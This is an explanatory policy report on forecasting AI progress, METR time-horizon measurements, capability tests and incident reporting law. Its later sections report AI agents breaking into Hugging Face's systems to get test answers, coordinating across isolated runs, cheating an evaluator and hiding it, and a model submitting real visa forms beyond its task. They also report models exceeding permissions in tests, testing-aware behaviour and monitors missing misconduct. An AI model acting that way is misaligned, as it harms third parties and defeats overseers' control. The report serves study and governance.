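In mid-2026 the group published a simple way to estimate when this will happen. The method assumes that *u* − 1 doubles at a steady rate, where *u* is the factor by which AI speeds up programmers' work. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the group's forecasters, put *u* at 2, the doubling time at five months and the level needed at 20. So *u* − 1 would have to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, giving an estimate of spring 2028.

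The current value of *u* is uncertain. Anthropic's staff estimated that AI made them about four times as fast, while a METR study found a speed-up as low as 4%, which METR believed was an underestimate. With the other inputs unchanged, the staff's figure brings the milestone forward to the second half of 2027, and METR's lowest figure delays it until early 2030.

The group also uses two other methods, based on time horizons and company revenue. Kokotajlo was struck that all three gave similar dates. But the same people chose the inputs for all three, and they acknowledge they may have unconsciously favoured values that fitted their existing views.

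In 2025 the group's model had forecast a slightly harder milestone for December 2028. Eli Lifland, another member, preferred 2030 to allow for errors in the model, and later thought that date looked closer. The mid-2026 forecasts then moved slightly earlier. The group also discovered that some members had assumed governments would not act to slow AI down, although its documents implied that the forecasts allowed for such action. The forecasts now describe what happens if AI advances as fast as is technically feasible, so a government that plans to intervene shouldn't read them as predictions.

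### Conditional forecasts

A *conditional forecast* gives the chance of one event if another happens. It can show which future evidence would settle an argument. For METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025), 8 experts and 10 superforecasters estimated the chance that AI progress would become at least three times as fast by 2029. The experts' median was 20% and the superforecasters' was 8%. When they assumed that AI had outperformed human researchers on month-long, open-ended projects, the medians became 20.5% and 18%, so most of the disagreement disappeared.

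Nearly all the movement came from the superforecasters. Even this impressive result would apparently do little to change the typical expert's view. Neither group thought success on day-long research tasks would be very informative, because many already expected it by 2027. This is useful to a government choosing which tests to pay for, though it comes from only 18 people.

Experts gave each of four extreme events, such as world energy use doubling or halving within a year, a median chance above 18%, while superforecasters put each below 0.5%. The gap remained when both groups assumed that AI progress had tripled in speed, so they also disagreed about how faster progress would affect society.

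Conditional forecasts about policies need particular care because governments often act when danger is already high. Suppose calm and dangerous periods are equally likely, and a safety law halves the chance of disaster in either.

| Period | Chance that the law passes | Disaster without the law | Disaster with the law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calm | 10% | 2% | 1% |
| Dangerous | 90% | 20% | 10% |

A law that halves the risk of a disaster can seem to more than double it in forecasts, because the law is more likely to pass in a dangerous period. A perfectly accurate forecaster might, for example, put the chance of a disaster at 9.1% if the law passes and 3.8% if it doesn't. To avoid this problem, a ministry should describe the circumstances in the question, or ask just before the decision, when forecasters already know how dangerous the period is.

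### Which questions to ask

A government will learn most from questions that have a clear answer within about two years and bear on a decision it has to make.

| Instead of asking | A ministry could ask |
|---|---|
| When will AGI arrive? | What is the chance that a public model reaches a time horizon of 40 hours at 80% success by the end of 2027, 2028 and 2029? |
| How dangerous are AI cyberattacks? | Will NCSC attribute the shutdown of a British hospital's systems to an AI agent acting alone before 2029? |
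| Would more testing make AI safer? | Given today's level of threat, how likely is such a shutdown if AISI's budget doubles next year, and how likely if it stays the same? |

Officials should write down who will judge the outcome of each question and by what criteria, and test the wording on a few people first. They should put the questions to both experts and superforecasters, since neither group has been reliably more accurate, and publish the spread of answers alongside the median. Repeating the questions every few months would show whether a forecast had gone out of date, as the panel's time-horizon forecast nearly did within three weeks.

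Forecasters can't yet give a government a dependable figure for the chance of human extinction by 2100. But the government could ask them why they disagree and turn each reason into a question whose answer will be known sooner.

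## Capability trends and early-warning tests

Many of the questions that forecasters can settle within two years are about what AI models can do, and settling them requires testing the models. Repeated tests also show a trend that a ministry can project forward. Testing for dangerous abilities can give a government warning before anyone uses them to cause harm.

### Scaling laws

A *scaling law* is a formula that relates a model's loss (its average error in predicting text) to the resources that went into training it. Researchers fit the formula to past training runs. A simple version is:

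*L* = *L*₀ + *aC*^(−*b*)

Here *C* is computing power, *L*₀ is the error that would remain however much computing power a developer used, and *a* and *b* are constants. If *b* were 0.05, using ten times the computing power would cut the error above *L*₀ by about 11%. A developer can fit the curve to several small models and estimate the error of a much larger one before paying to train it.

Predicting a model's loss is of little use to a minister, because particular abilities can appear suddenly even as loss falls smoothly. METR, a non-profit, publishes time horizons, which are easier to understand because they are measured in human working time.

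### How METR measures a time horizon

METR introduced the time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). The current procedure, which METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes, goes as follows:

1. METR collects self-contained tasks that a computer can mark, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cyber security.
2. It pays skilled professionals to do the tasks as fast as they can, and averages the times of those who succeed. It uses a geometric mean, which limits the effect of one very slow person. Where it has no reliable human times, it relies mainly on expert estimates.
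3. It gives an AI model suitable tools and runs it six times on each task. Staff check suspicious runs for cheating.
4. It fits a curve to the results: ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)) = α − β log₂ *t*. Here *p* is the model's chance of success and *t* is the human time. A more capable model has a higher α, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer.
5. It finds the task length at which *p* is 50%. The left side of the equation is then zero, so the horizon is 2^(α/β).

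An invented model with α = 2.4 and β = 0.6, with time measured in hours, has a 50% horizon of 2⁴, or 16 hours. Its 80% horizon is 3.2 hours, and its 99% horizon is under five minutes. A headline figure given without its success rate can therefore be very misleading. METR publishes the 50% and 80% horizons but not the 99% one, which would require many more very short tasks and would be sensitive to a few faulty ones. The expert panel forecast the 80% horizon, whereas the figures below are for the 50% horizon.

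A horizon of 16 hours refers to tasks that take people about 16 hours. AI agents are usually several times faster on the tasks they complete, so the horizon does not mean that the model works alone for that long. The model's chance of success also varies among tasks of the same length, so it is not even on every 16-hour task. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of roughly that length, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

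The human times also come from people new to the task, such as a freelancer who has never seen the company's code. An experienced employee might do the same work much faster. Most jobs also involve other people, and their results aren't scored automatically. METR found that AI agents did worse on messier tasks, so an agent with an eight-hour horizon is still far from able to automate a working day.

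### How fast the horizon grows

The 2025 paper found that the longest horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In January 2026, METR expanded its test from 170 to 228 tasks and re-estimated the trend. Figures from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) show that the estimate depends heavily on which models the analyst includes.

| Models included | Doubling time | Implied growth in a year |
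|---|---|---|
| From 2019 | 196 days | 3.6-fold |
| From 2023 | 131 days | 6.9-fold |
| From 2024 | 89 days | 17-fold |

Progress may have accelerated, but shorter periods contain fewer models, so their trends are less certain. The trend also depends on the choice of tasks. The doubling time since 2023 was 165 days on the old tasks and 131 days on the new ones, partly because the new tasks raised GPT-5's estimated horizon by 55% and lowered that of one version of GPT-4 by 57%.

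By then the best models were almost too capable for the test to measure. To estimate a model's horizon, METR needs some tasks the model can do and some it can't, according to the newsletter Understanding AI. Claude Opus 4.6 could do some of the hardest tasks. Its estimated horizon was about 12 hours, but the plausible range ran from 5 to 66 hours. Only 31 of the 228 tasks were eight hours or longer, and METR had timed people on five of those. In May 2026 METR warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

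### The November 2026 update

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published METR's answer to this problem, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, on 20 November. They added far longer tasks and more open-ended ones. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that growth in the time horizon was still exponential. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing reporting by The Information, says the horizon had reached about a working week and was doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

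The models did worse where the work needed judgement. In one task they designed new tests for AI systems, and METR's researchers found none of the designs clearly useful. In another, they were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. One likely reason is the way companies train models. Reinforcement learning rewards a model for successful attempts, which is easy when a computer can check the answer, as it often can in mathematics and coding. It's much harder when success is vague or takes months to become clear, as with the choice of a research direction.

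A ministry should therefore be careful about applying the 3.6-month figure to other kinds of work. For the tasks it does describe, the doubling time makes a large difference to planning. Suppose the horizon is now 40 hours, and a government wants to know when it will reach 167 hours, about a working month. That takes log₂(167/40), or about 2.06 doublings. If the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, it will reach 167 hours in about 7 months, in mid-2027. If it returns to doubling every 7 months, it will take about 14 months, until early 2028. A department that needs a year to write a rule would finish in time only in the second case, with about two months to spare.

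Measuring AI capabilities is also getting harder, partly because longer tasks take more specialist time. METR would need 3,200 hours of specialist work, nearly two years for one person, to time two people on each of 50 new 32-hour tasks. Open-ended tasks also need experts to mark them, and experts can disagree.

Cheating also makes test results harder to interpret. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release, the measured horizon depended heavily on how METR detected and counted attempts to exploit flaws in the test. Counting those runs as successes overstates the model's ability to do the work, but counting them as failures may understate it, because a model that takes a shortcut might have been able to do the task properly.

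### What the critics changed

Two statistical critiques appeared in autumn 2026. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on METR's 228 tasks. METR's method assumes that each doubling of the time a task takes humans makes it harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian instead estimated the relationship between human time and difficulty from the data. They found that 30-minute tasks were barely more difficult for AI than two-minute tasks, while outside that range difficulty rose roughly as METR assumed. Their model was also better at predicting whether systems would succeed on tasks not used to fit it.

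So a rise from 3 to 30 minutes was a much smaller achievement than a rise from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold. This matters most for progress between 2023 and early 2025, when the leading models' horizons rose from about 4 minutes, for GPT-4, to about an hour. It matters less for current models, whose horizons are far above the flat stretch. But the relationship between task length and difficulty could change again for tasks that last weeks, and there are too few of those to tell. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute that the measured horizons have grown exponentially.

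The November critique concerns the human times, which METR treats as exact even though some rest on only a few attempts and, for 29% of the 228 tasks, METR used an expert's figure instead. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) carried this uncertainty through the whole calculation. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons were much less certain. A consistent error as large as the typical difference between people would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Counting failed human attempts, which METR leaves out of its averages, raised the horizons by 28 to 47%.

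For the date of a 167-hour horizon, an error of that size matters about as much as the dispute over the doubling time.

| True horizon now | Wait if it doubles every 3.6 months | Wait if it doubles every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 17 hours | 12 months | 23 months |
| 40 hours | 7 months | 14 months |
| 92 hours | 3 months | 6 months |

A 10% change in the doubling time, by contrast, would move the middle row by less than a month in the first column and about six weeks in the second. Officials can therefore trust the rate of growth more than the claim that AI can do "a week's work".

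ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR gave its hardest tasks to its most skilled people. If it did, the recorded times for those tasks would be too short compared with those for the easier tasks, and the true horizon would have grown faster than the published one. METR would have to release more data to settle this.

Neither critique can show whether the tasks represent the work that matters. *How to game the METR plot*, an earlier critique, pointed out that only 14 tasks fell in the range of lengths that mattered most at the time, so one or two extra successes could raise a horizon considerably. Many of those tasks were cyber security puzzles and machine-learning exercises, which AI companies train their models to do, so horizons on them could rise faster than general ability. November's weaker results on judgement are consistent with that concern, but also with a model that is improving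 at everything at different speeds.

### Saturation and contamination

A test is *saturated* when the best models score so close to full marks that their scores no longer show which is better. Leading tests often become saturated within two years of release, according to Sarma and colleagues. In *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI reports scores of 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4 (very hard mathematics problems), 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 (puzzles) and 100% on ExploitBench (cyber security).

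Models can differ greatly in reliability even after a test is saturated. Suppose one model fails on 1 question in 100 and another on 1 in 1,000. On a test of 100 questions, the first gets full marks about 37% of the time and the second about 90%. A perfect score is therefore weak evidence of which model was tested, even though the second fails a tenth as often. A government that followed only the saturated test would see scores level off while models kept improving.

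*Contamination* occurs when test questions or their answers get into a model's training data. The model may then recall an answer instead of working it out, and its score will overstate how well it would do on new problems. Researchers have found contamination in many widely used tests. Sarma and colleagues recommend tests with new questions every month, questions that a program generates during the test, and secret questions under strict access controls. However, outsiders can't check secret questions for mistakes.

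Some organisations combine many tests into one index, so that new tests can replace saturated ones. On the research institute Epoch AI's index, GPT-6 Astra scored 166 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164. But in software engineering alone, Fable 5.1 scored 167 and Astra 164, according to Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. A ministry worried about a particular danger needs the scores for the relevant skills as well as the overall score.

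Real work is harder to saturate than tests. Epoch AI gave six models, including the two at the top of its index, tasks from its own staff's work. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee. One institute's work is a narrow sample, but the result is a reason not to treat full marks on a test as proof that a model can do the corresponding job.

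### How much AI speeds up AI research

AI that speeds up AI research could shorten the timeline in every other forecast a government makes. Sarma and colleagues call the degree of acceleration the leading indicator most relevant to sudden gains in capability. They also note that only AI companies can measure it well, and that these companies may be reluctant to share the results with competitors or regulators.

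The simplest measure is to ask researchers how much faster they work with AI. Cotra (2026) reports in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic's staff now informally estimate a speedup of about twelve times. An earlier staff estimate was four times. People may judge their own speed poorly, and a researcher who writes code twelve times as fast may still have to wait for an experiment to run.

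METR spent months examining Anthropic from the inside to try to measure AI's effect on the pace of AI progress, and published its findings on 5 November 2026. Scores on Anthropic's internal index of its models' abilities, which is modelled on Epoch AI's, had risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, according to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026). METR estimated more broadly that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. It thought AI was probably responsible for most of the acceleration but had no decisive evidence of the cause.

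The 1.9 figure is accurate only if a point on the index represents the same amount of progress everywhere on the scale. Real progress has accelerated by less if points near the top represent smaller advances than points lower down, and by more if they represent larger ones.

Outsiders can't check much of the reasoning in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers. METR was free to publish its main conclusions and disclose the redactions. It also acknowledged that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. A government that wanted to rely on the study would need its own staff to see the full version.

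Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the study or see the unredacted version, worked out how much faster researchers would have to be to double the pace of progress:

1. Capability grows through more computing power and through better software. If the computing power for training grows no faster than before, software has to improve more than twice as fast to double the total. If each had contributed half, software would need to improve three times as fast. Cotra uses a range of two to three.
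2. Better software requires both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally and only labour speeds up, the output grows with the square root of labour. A two- to threefold improvement then needs four to nine times as much labour.
3. Easy ideas run out sooner when research goes faster, so keeping up the pace takes still more. Cotra's rough estimate is ten times.

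That is close to what Anthropic's staff reported, but the agreement is weak support because the result depends heavily on labour's assumed share of the research process. If that share were two-thirds instead of half, the second step would give about 3 to 5 times. At one-third, it would give 8 to 27 times.

Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold that is met when capabilities progress twice as fast as they did before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the cause. The company told investors that it "may imminently meet" this threshold, and Cotra thinks the company has already met it. METR's range of 1.3 to 3 includes values below and above the twofold threshold.

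Whether progress will keep accelerating is even less certain. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, emphasises METR's finding that no observed bottleneck would prevent further acceleration, and argues that simple extrapolation puts full self-improvement less than a year away. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, considers the study strong evidence that AI will automate AI research sooner than expected, but weaker evidence that progress would then keep accelerating with a fixed amount of computing power. A doubling of speed shows that a shortage of computing power does not prevent all gains, but the shortage could still limit them later. A government could watch for this by asking companies how long researchers wait for experiments, as well as how fast they write code.

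### From a test result to a future risk

A *capability evaluation* is a test of what a model can do, including things that could cause serious harm. Used as an early warning, it supports an argument of this kind:

1. A model has completed a dangerous task in a test.
2. The test is close enough to reality for the success to carry over.
3. People who want to cause harm will be able to use a model this capable.
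4. Defences won't have improved enough by then.
5. So this kind of harm is a realistic prospect.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests AI systems on *cyber ranges*, simulated computer networks where testers can safely observe an attack. Between April and December 2026, the best result went from 3 successes in 10 attempts on a small network to success in every completed run on AISI's hardest network.

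The December result firmly establishes the first premise, but the second holds better for some targets than for others. Nobody was defending the test network, so the result is a strong warning for an organisation that would not notice an intruder for days, but a weaker one for a bank whose security team watches its network around the clock. AISI could repeat the test under more realistic conditions, with active defenders and without the setup error that gave the models extra access.

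The third premise depends on access, because AISI had switched off the safeguards, which an ordinary user can't do. But in mid-2026 the Government Office for Science estimated that downloadable models lag closed ones by about three months. If that lag applies to hacking skills, which it may not, attackers could download a comparable model in about March 2027. The fourth premise then depends on how much hospitals and power companies can repair by the spring. Officials can find that out by inspecting those hospitals and companies, without further tests of AI.

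A failed test, such as GPT-5.6 Sol's on the same network, can understate even the tested model's abilities. A model that succeeds 10% of the time will fail ten attempts in a row about 35% of the time. An attacker who used it once against each of 20 similar networks could still expect to break into two. Testers should report how many attempts they made and how far the model got, since a model that fails at the last stage is much closer to success than one that fails at the start.

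### The safety margin between tests

Because models improve between tests and governments need time to respond, a warning has to come at a level of capability well below the dangerous one. The gap between the two levels is the *safety margin*.

Suppose officials judge that a model would be dangerous once it could complete cyber tasks that take an expert 160 hours. Testers examine the leading models every three months, and hospitals need six months to prepare. In the worst case, a model passes the warning level just after a test, so testers don't notice for three months and hospitals aren't ready for another six. The warning level has to be low enough that models can't advance from it to 160-hour tasks in those nine months.

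| Doubling time of task length | Growth in nine months | Highest safe warning level |
|---|---|---|
| 8 months | 2.2-fold | 73 hours |
| 4.7 months | 3.8-fold | 42 hours |
| 3.6 months | 5.7-fold | 28 hours |

The first two doubling times are AISI's cyber estimates from November 2025 and February 2026, and the last is the November 2026 figure for METR's tasks. A government that set its warning level at 73 hours in November 2025 would have had to lower it to 42 hours in February 2026. With monthly tests, it could set the level at about 57 hours, assuming a doubling time of 4.7 months. Hospitals would still need six months to prepare even if testing were constant, so faster preparation is as valuable as more frequent tests.

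A lower warning level will set off more preparations for dangers that arrive late or never. The calculation assumes steady growth, and a margin based on an average trend might not have covered the jump from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra. Testers can reduce this risk by examining models during training and by building a harder test while models still fail the current one.

### What testers miss

*Elicitation* means getting a model to show its full ability. It takes good instructions, suitable tools and enough computing time, and testers with a deadline may not manage it. After a model's release, thousands of users look for better ways to use it, and some succeed. A test result is therefore closer to a minimum than a maximum estimate of the model's ability, unless the test was easier than the real task.

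Even the software around a model can affect how well it performs. When METR changed the system it uses to run its tests, GPT-4o's horizon on the same tasks fell from 9.2 minutes to 6. Chance explains some of the differences between the two systems, but METR found that GPT-4o and another OpenAI model, o3, did significantly better with the old one. If attackers could achieve twice the horizon that testers measure, the 42-hour warning level in the table would have to fall to 21 hours.

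Testers also need time and access. METR takes at least one or two weeks to measure a model, and by August 2026 it had published no time horizon for several recent ones, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. When METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI gave it access to the model's unedited reasoning, which makes it easier to spot the model cheating. In return, METR signed a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI had to approve the published summary. A government institute that accepts similar terms should settle beforehand what it may tell ministers, even if it can't tell the public.

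Capability evaluations also don't show what a model will choose to do with its abilities. OpenAI tests this separately by giving models difficult or impossible tasks and checking whether they exceed their permissions. Without OpenAI's product safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond the authorised target 48% of the time, and GPT-6 Astra never did. Results are harder to interpret when models notice they are being tested, because those models may behave differently in real use.

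## Incident reports and near misses

A test covers the situations its designers thought of. To learn how AI systems behave in other situations, officials depend largely on cases where something went wrong and somebody noticed.

### Incidents, near misses and hazards

An *incident* is an event in which an AI system contributes to actual harm. Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026), in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, count physical injury, disruption to critical infrastructure, infringement of rights and loss of property as harms. A *near miss* is an event that could have caused serious harm but did not. A *hazard* is a condition that could lead to harm, even if nothing has happened yet.

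Letting an AI agent change a hospital's prescriptions without a human check is a hazard. If the agent orders ten times the right dose, the error is a near miss if a pharmacist notices in time and an incident if the patient takes the dose and falls ill. The OECD's incident monitor uses "hazard" for events as well as conditions, so its hazards include near misses.

US agencies have added a category of incident based on what the AI did rather than the harm it caused. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (NIST, NSA and CISA, 2026) defines a *control incident* as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise its operator's limits or oversight. ("Super intelligence" is the current US administration's term for advanced AI.) Such an incident counts even if it affects no outsider. The agencies exclude actions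 that an attacker tricked the agent into taking.

One case shows why the definition of an incident matters. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes an Anthropic model that was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted it there. It filed 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August 2026, and the department processed none of them. A database that recorded only harm would probably leave this case out, but it looks very much like a control incident.

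### Why aviation and medicine study close calls

In autumn 1974 a United Airlines crew approaching Dulles airport, near Washington, misunderstood an instruction, descended too early and narrowly missed a mountain. The airline warned its own pilots. About six weeks later a TWA crew made the same mistake and hit the mountain, killing all 92 people on board. In 1976 the United States set up a confidential reporting system to pass such warnings between airlines. NASA runs it, so pilots can report mistakes without going to their regulator, and those who promptly report an unintentional violation can usually avoid a penalty. The protection does not cover accidents or crimes.

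Hospitals collect reports of near misses so that they can fix the causes before anyone is harmed. A pharmacist who catches an overdose may also have found the confusing label that caused the error, and the hospital can then change the label.

Near misses are also more common than accidents, so patterns show up sooner. Suppose an AI agent oversteps its permissions once in 1,000 tasks, and one overstep in 50 causes harm. Over 10,000 tasks, its developer can expect about ten oversteps but has only an 18% chance of seeing a harmful one. A company that records only harm will probably conclude that the agent is safe. Studying near misses helps prevent accidents only if the two have similar causes, and nobody has enough AI cases to know how often they do.

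### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to get the answers to a cyber security test. No human directed the individual steps. OpenAI had run the test without its usual safeguards, to measure the models' full ability (OpenAI, 2026). *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, by the UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, adds that the agents communicated across runs that OpenAI had meant to keep separate, cheated an evaluator and tried to hide the cheating.

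Fortune (2026) traces the breach of Hugging Face to 7 May, when OpenAI was testing an unreleased model. The AI agents entered Hugging Face's servers on 9 July. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July and told the police, without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI identified its own models as the source on 21 July, 75 days after the first events.

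Hugging Face's defences worked fairly well, and its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) credits a monitoring system that uses AI to sort security alerts. It is less clear what OpenAI noticed and when. Küsters, in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, concludes from a conference talk by OpenAI staff that the monitoring meant to catch the behaviour missed it, and that an unrelated outage exposed it about two months later. But the San Francisco news site Mission Local reports that OpenAI acknowledged detecting irregular activity in May. Both accounts could be true if staff saw early signs and did not understand them.

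The outside investigation could not settle this. The research groups METR and Redwood Research examined only the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July. They found that about 1,200 agents had discovered a shared message board and about 700 had joined the attack. At OpenAI's request, the two groups agreed not to assess the company's safeguards or how well it had investigated and fixed the problem.

The UN panel, a group of 40 experts appointed by the General Assembly, published its brief on the case in September. In UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026), its co-chair Yoshua Bengio names three conditions that researchers had long warned could lead to loss of control:

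- a misaligned goal, meaning one that conflicts with what people intended
- the capability to pursue it
- an environment that allows it

Here the agents tried to get the answers by illegitimate means, had the skill to succeed, and worked in a test environment that failed to contain them. The panel accepts that the immediate lesson is that basic cyber security was neglected. It is more concerned that current training can lead agents to adopt goals of their own, knowingly break safety instructions and conceal what they do.

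The brief does not predict a severe loss of control or estimate its probability or timing. It also does not treat this uncertainty as evidence that future systems will stay controllable. This restraint is right, because a single case can show that something is possible but provides very little evidence of how often it will happen.

Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, argue that the panel treats a failure of corporate oversight as a technical mystery and neglects ordinary corporate liability. Both explanations can be true, since a badly aligned model can escape from a badly secured test. But the investigators could study the agents' behaviour in detail and had agreed not to examine much of the company's, so the public record was always likely to contain more evidence about the model.

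### What other companies found when they looked

Nine days after OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into the real systems of three organisations (*Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, 2026). It had reviewed 141,006 past test runs and found the problem in six of them, according to TechSpot. By 9 September it had disclosed a fourth incident. The models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. Anthropic judged that they had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly, though it found no attempt at concealment. On 4 August, AISI reported a separate incident from its own tests, not counted among these four, in which the testers had deliberately given a Claude model internet access.

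*Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) points out that other developers also found cases that nobody had discovered or disclosed before. So before July, an official reassured by the lack of reports would have been relying on companies that had not yet checked their records.

### From an event to a lesson

A working reporting system would handle a serious event roughly as follows:

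1. The developer detects the event, stops the agent and preserves the logs.
2. It tells the people affected and a named government office by a fixed deadline, even if it does not yet know the cause.
3. The office ranks the report by severity and sends the worst cases, including near misses, to independent investigators.
4. The investigators examine the logs, interview staff and identify the causes, including any failures by the company.
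5. The developer fixes the problem, and somebody else checks the fix before the agent resumes work.
6. The office warns other developers and publishes what it can without helping attackers.

Detecting an incident can take longer than reporting it. In July 2026 an Anthropic model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police. Hoefer reports that the company detected it in late September and told the police in early October. Legal deadlines usually start when a developer discovers an incident, so a 72-hour deadline would have shortened this delay of more than two months by a few days at most, while better monitoring could have shortened it by far more.

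Existing systems are weakest in the later steps. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* notes that the EU does not require an independent investigation, or require developers to share lessons routinely across the industry. It recommends both, along with rules on which data developers must keep and more reliable ways of tracing an agent to its operator. Such tracing could have helped Hugging Face during the five days when it did not know who had attacked it.

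Getting companies to report candidly is harder. A report that explains exactly what engineers knew, and when, can help prevent the next incident, but it can also help someone sue the company. GovAI suggests piloting *safe harbours*, which give companies some legal protection for early and honest reports. Tucker and colleagues would presumably worry that this weakens liability further. American aviation offers a compromise by protecting pilots who report mistakes but not those who have caused an accident.

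### What the law requires

The table shows the position in early December 2026.

| Place | Who must report | What | Deadline | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California (SB 53) | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | Critical safety incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | In force since January 2026 |
| New York (RAISE Act) | Large developers, with annual revenue above $500 million | Critical safety incidents | 72 hours | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
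| European Union (AI Act) | Providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", presumed above 10²⁵ operations | Serious incidents | "Without undue delay" | In force since August 2025, with enforcement from August 2026 |
| US federal guidance | Mainly organisations training or testing advanced agents | Control incidents and near misses | No legal deadline | Voluntary, published in October 2026 |

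California's reports go to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and urgent ones go to an authority such as the police. From 2027 the office must publish an annual summary without company names. California also has a $500 million revenue threshold, but it applies to heavier duties such as publishing a safety framework. The threshold was raised from $100 million while the bill was in the legislature, according to the California State Assembly. New York's figures come from *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026). Illinois has passed a similar law, which also takes effect in 2027 (AEI, *Regulating the Frontier*, 2026).

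In the EU, reports go to the European Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities. A voluntary code of practice gives more precise deadlines for a first report: two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cyber security breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm.

The Hugging Face breach shows how much these duties leave out. A California official told a hearing in August that it "did not meet the threshold". The state's definition centres on death, injury and catastrophic risk. It also covers a model deceiving its developer, but not during an evaluation designed to provoke deception. New York's law was not yet in force. Küsters thinks the case probably falls outside the EU's duty too, because the AI Act exempts testing before a model goes on the market. That is debatable, because OpenAI's account names GPT-5.6 Sol alongside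 "an even more capable pre-release model", which suggests that Sol was already on sale. OpenAI did notify the EU authorities.

A developer's most dangerous tests usually take place before release, so this exemption covers the period when a government most needs reports. Küsters points out that aviation investigators examine accidents on test flights as well as commercial ones. GovAI recommends extending mandatory reporting to training, evaluation and internal use.

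In October 2026 a White House task force told developers to disclose incidents immediately and put a defence official in charge of designing the process. California can accept equivalent federal standards in place of its own, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2025), so developers might eventually file one report instead of several. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) observes that companies still decide how, when and what to report after AI breakouts.

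In November 2026 Qiao and colleagues reported that fewer than 30% of the 24 countries they assessed, or at most seven, had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. They used public information up to 31 August, so the figure doesn't reflect the American guidance or any confidential arrangements. They also warn against drawing conclusions about countries outside the sample. Weak reporting in one country affects others too because, as the UN panel notes, no single organisation or country sees enough incidents to identify every pattern.

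Laws aimed at the largest developers will also miss many agents. Matias and Zhang point out that people had downloaded or deployed hundreds of thousands of agent tools by early 2026. If one of them causes harm while running on a freely downloaded model, the model's developer may never hear of it.

### Public databases

Anyone can use the public databases, which also cover countries without a reporting law. The OECD's monitor collects news stories automatically and uses AI to summarise them. The AI Incident Database, run by a non-profit, accepts submissions from the public. Its editors group reports of the same event under one number.

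Incident counts depend on how reports are grouped. The OECD's monitor has at least three entries on the Hugging Face breach: *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026), *OpenAI AI Models Escape Testing Environment, Breach Hugging Face and Other Platforms* (2026) and *Autonomous AI Models Escape Testing, Attack Hugging Face, Prompting US Investigation* (2026). The last also covers cases at Meta and Anthropic. An analyst who counted entries would count the breach at least three times and miss that the last entry covers several separate cases.

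The summaries can mislead too. One describes a breach of Hugging Face "and four other platforms", but OpenAI reported access to a single account on each of four other services, not a breach of the services themselves. The OECD labels the summaries as AI-generated and says they are not its official view. They are useful for finding cases, but an analyst should check the original disclosures before relying on the details.

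Neither kind of database can include an event that nobody has made public. In September, Reuters linked OpenAI's agents to the May hijacking of a German website. A legal duty to report incidents could have brought the case to a government's attention sooner, if the duty covered tests and the company had noticed the hijacking.

### What a rising count means

GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026) predicts that such incidents will become more frequent and more consequential. More reports would not be enough to show that AI systems were becoming less safe, because use and detection may also be rising. The figures below are invented.

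| | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
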